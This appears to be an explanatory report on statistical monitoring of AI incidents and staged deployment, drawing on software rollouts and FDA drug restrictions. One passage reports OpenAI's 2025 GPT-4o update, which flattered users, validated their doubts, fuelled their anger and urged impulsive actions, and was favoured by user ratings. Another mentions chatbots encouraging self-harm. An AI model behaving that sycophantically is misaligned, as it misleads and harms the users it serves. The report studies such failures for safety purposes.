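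For agents, the amount of use that a clean test can support depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed at each step ten times out of ten. They calculate that the agent could make at least 169 attempts in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. A usage cap could hold an agent to such a limit, provided that users cannot pool their accounts or save the agent's progress and resume later.

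### The cost of looking every week

The 8 per cent chance of a false alarm applies to a single week. A company that checks every week and cuts use whenever it sees three incidents has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 12 weeks, and a 99 per cent chance in a year, even if its model never changes. If it tracks 50 kinds of incident, each averaging one a week, about four kinds will reach three incidents by chance in any given week.

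Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks at the data. The classic version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains for drug side effects. At each look, the analyst calculates how many times more probable all the data so far would be if the rate were raised than if it were normal. The analyst declares a problem if this ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts that the rate is normal if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching.

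For a company that wants to detect a tripled rate and accepts about a 5 per cent risk of each error, the limits on the ratio are 19 and 1/19. Three incidents in the first week give a ratio of 3.7, so the company keeps watching. Three more in the second week raise the ratio to 13, and three more in the third raise it to 49, which triggers the alarm. Five incidents in the first week would have triggered it that week. No incidents in the first two weeks would have lowered the ratio to 1/55 and ended the investigation.

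Wald's test requires a guess about how much the rate has risen. A later version, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, uses whatever increase fits the data best. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that analysts set the test's alarm level before monitoring starts, based on how many looks they plan and how much data they expect at each. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* reports that researchers in South Korea have used the test to check monthly for side effects of Covid-19 vaccines. Software firms use related tests to catch faulty updates.

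These methods assume that data already analysed will not be revised. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, show how much a single correction can matter. In their example, analysts compare the 28 days after a vaccination with the following 56 days, so a third of illnesses unrelated to the vaccine should fall in the first period. The analysts plan to test the data twice and accept a 5 per cent total risk of a false alarm, with at most half of that risk at the first test. By the first test, four people have fallen ill, all in the first period. This would happen by chance only 1.2 per cent of the time, so the analysts raise the alarm. A correction then shows that one of the four fell ill in the second period. Chance alone would put at least three of four illnesses in the first period 11 per cent of the time, more than double the risk the analysts had accepted for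 the whole study.

Reports of AI incidents are at least as open to revision, because early ones often get the cause wrong. Silva and Maro solve this by deciding in advance how many such errors to allow for and setting the alarm level high enough to tolerate them.

### Reports are not incidents

All these calculations assume that every incident is counted, but most operators and regulators see only the incidents that somebody reports. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* gives an estimate of about 6 per cent for the share of adverse drug events reported to systems like the one run by the US Food and Drug Administration. If AI incidents reached the operator at that rate, 3 million sessions without a report would rule out only a true rate above about 17 per million. To rule out a rate above one per million, the company would need 50 million sessions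 without a report, which takes 50 days at a million sessions a day and 500 days at a tenth of that volume.

Publicity changes the reporting rate, which makes it hard to compare report counts fairly over time. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. In New Zealand in 2007, the manufacturer of the thyroid drug Eltroxin changed the tablet's look, taste and inactive ingredients, but not its active ingredient. Reports of side effects then went from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, a rise that *The Nocebo Effect* attributes to patients' expectations.

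If publicity doubles the share of incidents that people report, the company with three incidents should have expected two reports that week instead of one. The chance of three or more is then 32 per cent, so the apparent warning is close to meaningless. Publicity can also cause real incidents by teaching people how to misuse a model, so the company cannot discount every report that follows a news story.

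Public counts of AI incidents have the same defects. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, for cases where chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Only six of the 2025 entries described individual people. The others included safety tests and an entry based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Much of the increase therefore reflects what companies and testers published that year, and is weak evidence on whether chatbots became more dangerous.

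Reporting delays are a particular danger when an operator wants to lift a cut. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that incidents with self-driving vehicles took an average of 170 days to appear in the same database. Anyone who relied on it would see few new incidents after almost any cut, because the reports would not have arrived yet. Reports may also fall because journalists have lost interest, or because the company made the cut after an unusually bad week and the next week would have been better anyway.

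An operator can avoid some of these problems by searching its own logs for incidents, using the same definition before and after the cut. No company can have people read 3 million conversations, so an automated classifier has to review most of them. Incidents the classifier misses still go unreported, and the company can estimate how many there are only by having people check a random sample of the conversations the classifier marked harmless.

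## Controlled tests: staged software rollouts

After a company changes its software, incidents may rise or fall because of news coverage, a holiday or a new mix of users rather than the change itself. Software companies account for this by giving the change to some users while withholding it from others. If they assign users at random, outside events affect both groups about equally. Any difference between the groups then comes from the change or from chance, and a statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

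Companies often build this comparison, known as an A/B test, into a staged rollout. A company first gives the new version to a small random share of users, perhaps 1 per cent, which engineers call a canary. It keeps a second random group of the same size on the old version. It watches metrics that must not get worse, such as the share of sessions that end in a crash. If the metrics have held up after a wait of hours or weeks, it gives the new version to a larger share of users and repeats the comparison. If the evidence is unclear, it can keep the share unchanged. If the new version is doing harm, the company rolls it back, returning everyone to the old one.

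### Four rings at Microsoft

Many companies release software in stages without a random comparison group. They start with volunteers, then look for complaints and metrics that get worse after the release. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft added an experiment to each stage, or ring. Volunteers differ from the public, so Microsoft compares volunteers who have the new feature with volunteers in the same ring who don't.

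| Ring | Who is in it | Usual duration | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood | Up to several hundred developers and staff volunteers | Days to a week | The feature works, and no serious fault worsens a key metric by more than about 10 per cent |
| Internal | Hundreds to thousands of staff | Up to a week | No such fault, and no fall in use of the product |
| Insiders | Tens to hundreds of thousands of outside volunteers | 2 to 4 weeks | The feature has its intended direct effect and harms no key metric |
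| Production | Hundreds of thousands to millions of ordinary users | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | The feature improves the product, sometimes at an acceptable cost elsewhere |

The conditions get stricter because larger groups reveal smaller effects. For a standard test, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16 × *σ*² / (*Δ* × *μ*)²

where *μ* is the metric's average, *σ* is its standard deviation and *Δ* is the smallest relative change the company wants to detect. Suppose one session in a hundred ends in a crash. If sessions are independent, detecting a 10 per cent rise in that rate takes about 160,000 sessions in each group. Detecting a 5 per cent rise takes four times as many.

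Running a test longer is a poor substitute for using a larger group, since the same people keep coming back. In the first ring for Office 365, a week was enough to detect a 10 per cent change in a crash metric. A second week added only about 20 per cent more users and lowered the smallest detectable change to about 8 per cent.

Xia and colleagues at Microsoft examined hundreds of Office rollouts from 2018. In the first two rings, 35 per cent had a statistically significant change in a metric that was not supposed to get worse, and 79 per cent of those changes showed up within three days. In the later rings, about 30 per cent had such a change. Some of these changes may have been improvements or flukes, so the figures don't show how many releases were harmful. Most changes in the first two rings were between 10 and 50 per cent, and the researchers thought the older method would have struggled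 to detect them so quickly. Most in the later rings were smaller than 10 per cent, which they considered almost impossible to detect with the older method.

In one of their examples, Microsoft tested a new default view for Word on Android phones in 2017. Most volunteers who commented said they liked it, but in the experiment engagement rose only among people who created or edited documents, about 30 per cent of users. Engagement fell among those who only read documents, and people switched out of the default view within five seconds 13 per cent more often. The team redesigned the feature.

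### How fast to expand

A long rollout stage with few users can do more damage than a short one with many. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, give the example of a change that costs LinkedIn 1 per cent of its revenue from each affected user. The company couldn't detect the loss even in two weeks if 10 per cent of users had the change, but could detect it in two days if 50 per cent did. Two weeks at 10 per cent costs as much as 1.4 days of full release, while two days at 50 per cent costs as much as one day. A company that holds a faulty model at a tenth of its usual volume while it waits for evidence could make the same mistake.

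LinkedIn ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, and its staff typically spent about six days at each of four stages, whatever the size of the stage. Xu and colleagues replaced this habit with a formula for the risk of moving to the next stage:

risk = |*δ*| × *r* × *q*

Here *δ* is the relative change in a metric among affected users, *r* is the share of traffic the feature affects, and *q* is the share of users who would get it. Suppose a feature cuts purchases by 4 per cent and affects half of all traffic. Giving it to 10 per cent of users would lower total purchases by 0.2 per cent, and giving it to 25 per cent would lower them by 0.5 per cent. If the company tolerates a loss of 0.3 per cent, it can release the feature to 10 per cent of users but not to 25 per cent. The formula also sets a minimum value for *r* and *q*, so that a very harmful feature cannot pass just because few people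 would see it.

A sequential test checks each day whether the risk is acceptable. LinkedIn allowed a 20 per cent chance of expanding a feature that was too risky, but only a 1 per cent chance of holding back an acceptable one, because it could spot bad features quickly. If the evidence was still unclear after seven days, the recommendation was to expand. These settings make sense when the likely damage is a few lost purchases, but a company releasing a model that might help someone hurt people would want settings closer to the reverse.

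Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments under the new rules. In the replay, 71 per cent reached the stage where half of users get the feature, in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. The rules flagged the other 29 per cent as too risky to continue. But the rules flag large improvements as well as large losses, and the researchers thought most of the flagged features were probably meant to change the metrics.

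*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019), a paper from Uber, compares several rules for choosing how many users get a release at each stage. The simplest is a fixed daily schedule, such as 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent of users. Another picks the number of users needed to detect a given change. A third picks the largest number that keeps the estimated chance of exceeding a preset loss at or below 10 per cent. Using data from a real, harmless release, the team ran 200 trials of each rule, then 200 more with an artificial fault that changed one metric by an average of 5 per cent.

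| Rule for the next stage | Average time to detect the fault | Average time to clear a harmless release | Faulty trials that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1, 5, 20, 50 per cent | 58 hours | 67 hours | 12 per cent |
| Fixed: 1, 10, 20, 50 per cent | 52 hours | 63 hours | 22 per cent |
| Large enough to detect a given change | 54 hours | 60 hours | 14 per cent |
| Small enough to limit the loss | 44 hours | 52 hours | 12 per cent |

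Every rule caught at least 97 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms in no more than 1.5 per cent of harmless trials. But detection could take 58 hours. On the slower fixed schedule, that falls on the third day, when a fifth of users already have the faulty feature. The rule that limits losses was the fastest in both directions, although Zhao and colleagues warn that other settings could change the ranking.

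Later work has refined both the stages and the tests. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) caps the total harm from each release and sizes each stage so that it is unlikely to push the total past the cap. *Let Them Peek* (Meta, 2026) replaces continuous monitoring with a limited number of planned checks, because product teams need to decide by a fixed date.

A larger practical problem is that engineers stop believing the alarms. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checks that every change to Meta's code or configuration must pass. The checks compare updated machines with others still on the old version, and a failure usually triggers a rollback. Some checks raised so many false alarms that engineers stopped investigating them. Meta began to measure each check's accuracy and let engineers test revisions on 30 days of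 past data. Within a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent. KL and colleagues don't report how many real faults the checks miss, and that number could easily rise if a company reduced false alarms by making its checks less sensitive. They are extending the system to report how badly and how widely a check has failed, so that the response can match the severity. A company would need the same information to choose between a small and a large cut in deployment volume.

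### Two updates that went to everyone

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers running its Falcon security software an update meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques (CrowdStrike, 2024). The update crashed 8.5 million computers, grounding airlines and disrupting hospitals (KL et al.).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. The detection rules had 21 input fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never read the missing value, and the tests and several live updates ran without problems. One of the new rules required a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read past the end of its list of values, which crashed Windows.

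Each computer crashed the next time Windows sent a certain kind of routine notification, so even a small first stage would very probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike has since added stages to the rollout of these updates. An update that passes canary testing goes to progressively larger groups of computers. CrowdStrike waits after each step to gather data and rolls the update back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to receive it.

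Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 even though it already staged its software releases. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to a database's permissions filled a configuration file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features that a machine-learning model uses to detect bots. The duplicates pushed it past 200, the most that the software routing customers' traffic could handle, and that software failed. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic recovered at 14:30, after engineers restored an earlier version of the file.

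The database change was gradual. Every five minutes, a query produced a new file, which was faulty only if the query had run on an updated part of the database. Each file went to the whole network, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Updating the database in stages didn't limit the damage, because the files weren't released to customers in stages. It also made the cause harder to find.

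Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published after a second configuration change caused another outage on 5 December, promised to release configuration changes as carefully as software. By the following May, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported that the work was complete. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic. This prediction is believable for a fault that causes errors straight away. Some updates go to free customers first, which protects paying customers but makes the first group less representative.

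Both companies had skipped staged rollouts for updates that help them keep ahead of attackers. Staging such an update leaves most customers without the new protection for longer. A company releasing an emergency filter for its language model would face the same choice.

### A test that favoured flattery

Companies also release language models in stages. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an assistant that first processed requests in the background while the old system answered users. It then served a small share of traffic, with an immediate fallback, before expanding by region and language. For a change to a model's instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5 to 10 per cent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. However, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of how well staged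 release works for models.

The best-documented failure is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at about 500 million.

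Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although none specifically flagged sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

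Random assignment cannot correct for a badly chosen metric. Users may well have preferred the new version, as the A/B test indicated. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all three. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. None of the tests the company used to approve a release checked for sycophancy.

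In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, it added that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Neither account includes the results of the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell whether the data contained warning signs.

The full release took about a day, while Microsoft's last two rings alone take at least four weeks. A slower release would have exposed fewer people and might have given experts time to press their doubts. But if OpenAI had used the same metrics, a slower release might only have produced stronger evidence that people liked the model. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good.

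### Harm that a rollout can miss

Staging works best on faults that are common, quick to appear and easy to measure. Rare faults are much harder to catch. If a model handles 10 million sessions a day and a fault causes harm in one session per million, a two-day canary with 1 per cent of users covers 200,000 sessions and has only an 18 per cent chance of including an incident. If the old and new versions split all traffic equally for a week and the new one had doubled the rate, the company could expect 35 incidents with the old version and 70 with the new, which would be fairly clear evidence. But by Microsoft's formula, detecting a 10 per cent rise in the rate would take 1.6 billion sessions in each group, or about 320 days.

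Some harm appears too slowly for a staged rollout to catch. A user may take several months to become dependent on a chatbot, long after the company has moved from the canary to full release. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes how a change can affect when results arrive as well as what they are. If the new version makes people report problems sooner, it will look worse than the old one at first, even if both cause the same number. The company may have to follow everyone for a fixed period before it can compare the versions fairly, and by then many more people may have been exposed to the new one.

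A small staged rollout is also likely to miss attackers. If ten of them are waiting to misuse a new model, there is about a one in ten chance that a random 1 per cent of users will include any. Those left out can wait for the full release.

Harm to people who don't use the product may not appear in the data. Someone who loses money to a scam email written by a model is in neither group, and the company may count the scammer as a satisfied customer. Random assignment also gives misleading results when harm spreads between groups. If users of the new version find and share a trick that also works on the old one, harm rises in both groups and the difference between them shrinks.

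An A/B test between two versions measures only the harm the new one adds. If attackers discover a weakness that both versions share, harm rises equally in each group and the test shows no difference. Many AI incidents may be of this kind, because people keep finding new ways to misuse models that have not changed.

### Why a rollback differs from a cut

In a rollback, everyone who loses the new version gets the old one. In the displacement terms used earlier, all of the removed sessions move to a substitute, but the company already knows roughly how dangerous that substitute is. A rollback is therefore usually better than throttling when the old version is sound, because throttling leaves some people with the faulty version and others with nothing or a competitor's product. Throttling becomes more attractive when the old version has the same fault or the company no longer has the servers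 or software to run it.

*Counterfactual Invariant Envelopes for Financial UX* (2026) describes a hypothetical streaming service that introduces cryptocurrency payments in stages, from 1 per cent of users to 10 per cent. If fraud rises more than 10 per cent above its usual level, an automatic controller either gives the feature to fewer people or returns to the previous stage. Giving the feature to fewer people is a form of throttling, but the case only illustrates the design and is not evidence of which response works better.

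Neither response undoes what has already happened. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that act outside the company's own systems. Restoring last week's agent does not recover money that this week's agent sent to the wrong account. The paper therefore recommends that a canary for such an agent limit what the agent may do as well as how much traffic it gets.

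A company could test throttling by capping usage for a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves. To find out whether the cap reduced harm, it would have to count incidents per customer, because a count per session would ignore the sessions that the cap prevented. It would also need to follow customers who left for another product and count any harm they did there. The experiments at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Uber measured the effects of new features, not of cuts in use.

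## Observational studies: drugs under restricted distribution

Drug regulators often have to decide what to do about a drug that helps many people and seriously injures a few. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can restrict such a drug instead of removing it, and researchers have measured prescriptions and injuries afterwards. Unlike the software companies, these researchers had no random comparison group, so most of them compared the periods before and after a restriction.

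### How the restrictions work

The FDA's main tool is the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a programme of safety conditions that a drug's manufacturer has to run, which Congress created in 2007. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA can require a REMS when it decides one is necessary for a drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. It has to consider how many people are likely to take the drug and for how long, how ill they are, how much the drug should help, how serious its side effects are, and whether its active ingredient is new.

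The FDA can also impose a REMS on a drug that people already take if the agency learns something new about a serious risk. The new information may come from a clinical trial, a scientific paper, an adverse event report or a new analysis of old data, or it may be evidence that an existing REMS isn't working. The law sets no minimum number of injuries or level of statistical confidence. Under the law, the manufacturer normally has 120 days to propose a programme and the FDA then has 180 days to act on the proposal, which is slow by the standards of a software company.

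The mildest programmes only provide information, such as a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest contain what the law calls "elements to assure safe use". The FDA can impose these only on a drug that it would otherwise refuse to approve or would withdraw, so they are an alternative to a complete shutdown, as throttling is. The FDA can require doctors to have special training or certification, pharmacies to be certified, and patients to show a test result before they receive the drug, be monitored regularly or enrol in a registry. It can also confine the drug to settings such as hospitals.

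Under O'Brien and colleagues' classification, these elements restrict who may use a product and for what, not how often. None of them limits the number of patients or doses. Volume may still fall because some patients don't qualify, cannot find a certified doctor, or give up on the paperwork. But this drop is mostly a side effect, and the law requires the FDA to limit it. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and must not unduly burden patients, especially those who are seriously ill or live far from medical care.

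The manufacturer must assess the programme after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. It can ask the FDA to relax or end the programme at any time if it gives adequate reasons, and the FDA can also order changes itself. But a REMS has no expiry date, and if the FDA misses its deadline for acting on a proposed change, the existing programme stays in force. The law therefore makes it easier to leave a restriction in place than to lift it.

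### Natalizumab returns to the market

The clearest case of a regulator restoring access to a drug after serious harm involves natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis treatment, and began shortly before the REMS law. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* reports that the FDA approved the drug in November 2004 based on one-year results from two trials. The manufacturer withdrew it the following February, after patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is often fatal.

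*Toxicities of Immunosuppressive Treatment of Autoimmune Neurologic Diseases* describes three cases. Two patients had taken natalizumab together with interferon beta-1a, another drug for multiple sclerosis. The third had Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and had previously taken a lot of immunosuppressive medicine. Two of the three died, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*.

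After the withdrawal, reviewers re-examined all the patients who had received natalizumab in clinical trials and found no further cases, according to *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*. Studies also suggested that the drug was about twice as good as its competitors at preventing relapses. In March 2006, an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously to bring it back, and the FDA agreed on 5 June.

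The FDA restricted distribution of natalizumab, and doctors were to prescribe it only to patients who had not done well on other treatments or could not tolerate them. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explained that patients also had to take it alone, because the FDA did not know enough about combining it with other treatments. FDAnews (2006) reported that the FDA allowed the drug's use while expecting more deaths, and described its decision as rare.

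The conditions were partly based on doctors' mistaken belief that natalizumab caused PML only in people who had weakened immune systems or were also taking another drug that acts on the immune system. In June 2008, one of the first cases appeared in a multiple sclerosis patient who had taken natalizumab alone. Researchers have since estimated that about 4 in every 1,000 natalizumab patients develop PML and that 70 to 75 per cent of those survive, which implies about 10 to 12 deaths per 10,000 patients.

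The trial records could hardly have revealed this. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* explains that the risk increases with time on the drug, particularly after two years. The absence of cases during shorter treatment is little evidence against a danger that takes longer to develop, however many patients were treated.

Patients treated after the drug's return provided the missing information about who is at risk. PML is caused by the JC virus, which most people carry without symptoms, and a blood test can detect antibodies to it. Patients without the antibodies have a PML risk of about 0.07 per 1,000. Patients with them have a six-year risk of 17 per 1,000, or 27 per 1,000 if they have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. Doctors can therefore avoid much of the danger by choosing patients at low risk.

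The natalizumab case supports the argument in Gans's model that some use is necessary to learn about a harm. The FDA would have struggled to discover the effect of long treatment if nobody had been taking the drug. But we cannot tell from this case how many infections the restrictions prevented, because no similar group of patients took natalizumab without the restrictions.

### Pregnancies on isotretinoin

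Isotretinoin, an acne drug once sold as Accutane, can cause severe birth defects. Since 2006, Americans have been able to get it only through a programme called iPLEDGE. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* explains that every patient, prescriber, pharmacy and wholesaler must register in a single database. A woman who could become pregnant needs two negative pregnancy tests before she starts treatment and another each month. She also has to name two forms of contraception, and her answers must match her doctor's.

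Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, compared the two years before iPLEDGE with the two years after it among 8,344 women in California who belonged to Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care organisation. They checked medical records to confirm each pregnancy. The pregnancy rate fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of isotretinoin. If the programme had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 69 per cent of the time.

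That result does not show that iPLEDGE failed, because the study was too small to tell. The women had only 29 pregnancies in 9,912 courses, and after statistical adjustment the data were compatible with anything from a 64 per cent fall in risk to a 61 per cent rise. By the formula Microsoft uses for its rollouts, the researchers would have needed about 20,500 courses in each period to detect even a halving of the rate. Shin and colleagues also compared iPLEDGE with an earlier safety programme, not with unrestricted sales, so their study does not measure the full effect of the restrictions.

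A larger study by Tkachenko and colleagues used adverse event reports sent to the FDA and found 6,740 pregnancies among women on isotretinoin between 1997 and 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Reports peaked at 768 in 2006, then fell, and have stayed between about 200 and 300 a year since 2011. Reported pregnancies fell by more than 60 per cent after iPLEDGE began, which on its own might suggest that the programme succeeded.

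But 2006 was also the year the programme began requiring every woman to register and take monthly tests, which probably revealed pregnancies that would previously have gone unreported. Better detection may therefore explain part of the peak. In an editorial about the study, which MDedge's *iPledge* summarised, the dermatologist Arielle Nagler suggested other reasons for the later fall. More women may have used long-acting contraception, and doctors may have grown tired of filing reports.

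Nagler also warned that the number of pregnancies could fall because women were having trouble getting the drug, HCPLive reported. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* cites some support for this, an analysis of US prescription claims which found that isotretinoin prescriptions declined after iPLEDGE began. Fewer courses would mean fewer pregnancies even if the risk per course stayed about the same.

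That would be throttling as a side effect, and an inefficient way to prevent harm. At Kaiser's later rate, turning away 1,000 women would prevent fewer than three pregnancies and deny the other 997 or so a treatment they could have used safely. Counting only pregnancies would make both groups look like evidence of success.

Canada offers a rough comparison because its pregnancy prevention programme is voluntary. A study of 59,271 women in four provinces found 3.1 to 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users during treatment, depending on how the researchers defined pregnancy, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* puts the US rate at 3 to 5 per 1,000 in most years under iPLEDGE, which is compulsory. The similar rates raise doubts about how much compulsion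 adds, but the two countries counted pregnancies differently and may have treated different kinds of patients.

The best data would come from iPLEDGE's own database, which records everyone who takes the drug and which of them become pregnant. As of 2019, the FDA had neither published those data nor said whether it thought the programme had succeeded.

### Fentanyl prescriptions fall and recover

Researchers can measure prescriptions far more precisely than rare injuries. In March 2012, the FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a group of fast-acting fentanyl products came fully into force. These lozenges, tablets and sprays treat sudden pain in cancer patients who already take strong opioids around the clock. People whose bodies aren't used to opioids may stop breathing after even a small dose. The REMS required every prescriber, pharmacy, distributor and patient to enrol,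 and prescribers and pharmacists to complete training.

*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) covers 99,601 prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 paid for by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. It uses an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a change, extends that trend to forecast what would have happened without the change, and compares the forecast with what did happen.

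Prescriptions were already falling by 1 per cent a month. When the programme began, they dropped by a further 26.7 per cent. Prescriptions for opioids in general showed no similar drop, so growing concern about opioids is unlikely to explain the drop. A sudden change at the expected time, with no matching change in a comparison series, is about the strongest evidence available from a before-and-after study.

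About a year later, prescriptions began to rise again, and they eventually returned to their earlier level. The number of doctors prescribing these products had also fallen, but it stayed low, so the remaining doctors must have written more prescriptions each. A company that limits how many customers can use its model, but not how much each may use it, could see total use recover in the same way.

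The programme had a more lasting effect on who received the drug. Before it began, about 30 per cent of first prescriptions went to patients with no sign of opioid tolerance in their records. That share fell by 22.5 per cent when the programme started, and then by about 2 per cent a month. If first prescriptions fell as much as prescriptions overall, the number going to these patients initially dropped by about 43 per cent, considerably more than the fall in volume. However, people without cancer received 72 per cent of prescriptions over the whole period, and their share did not change significantly in the main analysis.

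The study does not reveal where the other patients went. The initial drop was little more than one prescription a month for every 100,000 people insured. Even if all of those patients had switched to another opioid, the change would have been too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in opioid prescriptions. Fleischman and colleagues also counted prescriptions, not overdoses, so their results don't measure how many people the programme saved.

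### Five years of missed violations

The fentanyl programme looked much worse in the FDA documents that Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) obtained through a freedom of information request for *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*. The 4,877 pages included the manufacturers' annual assessments and the FDA's responses up to 2017.

The manufacturers relied heavily on surveys of whether people understood the rules. Among prescribers who answered, 87 per cent knew a year into the programme that patients without opioid tolerance must not take these products, and 92 per cent knew after five years. The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed that 65 per cent would be enough. But prescribers who know a rule may still break it, and fewer than 6 per cent of the prescribers contacted over the years completed a survey before it closed.

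The FDA eventually asked for an analysis of insurance claims as well. The four-year assessment found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51 per cent, had not been taking enough opioids beforehand to count as tolerant. A year later, the figure was between 35 and 55 per cent, depending on the product. These shares are higher than Fleischman and colleagues found, but the two analyses covered different patients and defined tolerance differently, so the difference doesn't show that the problem was growing.

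Some patients may have paid cash for earlier opioids, so the claims could wrongly suggest that they lacked opioid tolerance. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* checked for this by adding electronic health records and doctors' notes to the claims, but found little more evidence of tolerance. Prescriptions missing from the claims therefore probably explain only a small part of the apparent prescribing to non-tolerant patients.

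Meanwhile, the programme looked for violations through sources such as helpline calls and reports from the companies involved. From the second year on, the manufacturers reported no doctor prescribing to an intolerant patient, and they never reported removing a doctor for doing so. An AI company that waits for complaints before it investigates its approved customers could easily miss violations in the same way.

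The FDA had also loosened one of the main safeguards, which required doctors to sign a statement that their patient was opioid tolerant. After manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgement, the FDA let doctors state instead that they understood what tolerance meant. The agency had set no numerical target for harm or for inappropriate prescriptions, so no particular result would have forced it to tighten the programme. After five years, it concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives".

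### The Inspector General's review

The fentanyl programme was not the only one to fail. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covered all 199 programmes the FDA approved between 2008 and 2011. The reviewers examined the latest assessments of 49 of them and counted how many the FDA judged to have met all their goals.

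| Strictest part of the programme | Approved, 2008–2011 | No longer required by the end of 2011 | Assessments reviewed | Meeting all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet for patients | 119 | 92 | 11 | 4 |
| Communication with doctors | 48 | 7 | 19 | 2 |
| Elements to assure safe use | 32 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 199 | 100 | 49 | 7 |

The FDA judged that 21 of the 49 programmes were missing at least one goal. It could not tell for another 17, and its reviewers gave no verdict on four others. The most common failing was that patients or doctors did not understand the risks well enough, so a missed goal didn't necessarily mean that the drug was hurting more people. The reviewers could not say whether the programmes had reduced injuries, because the FDA had no reliable way to measure that.

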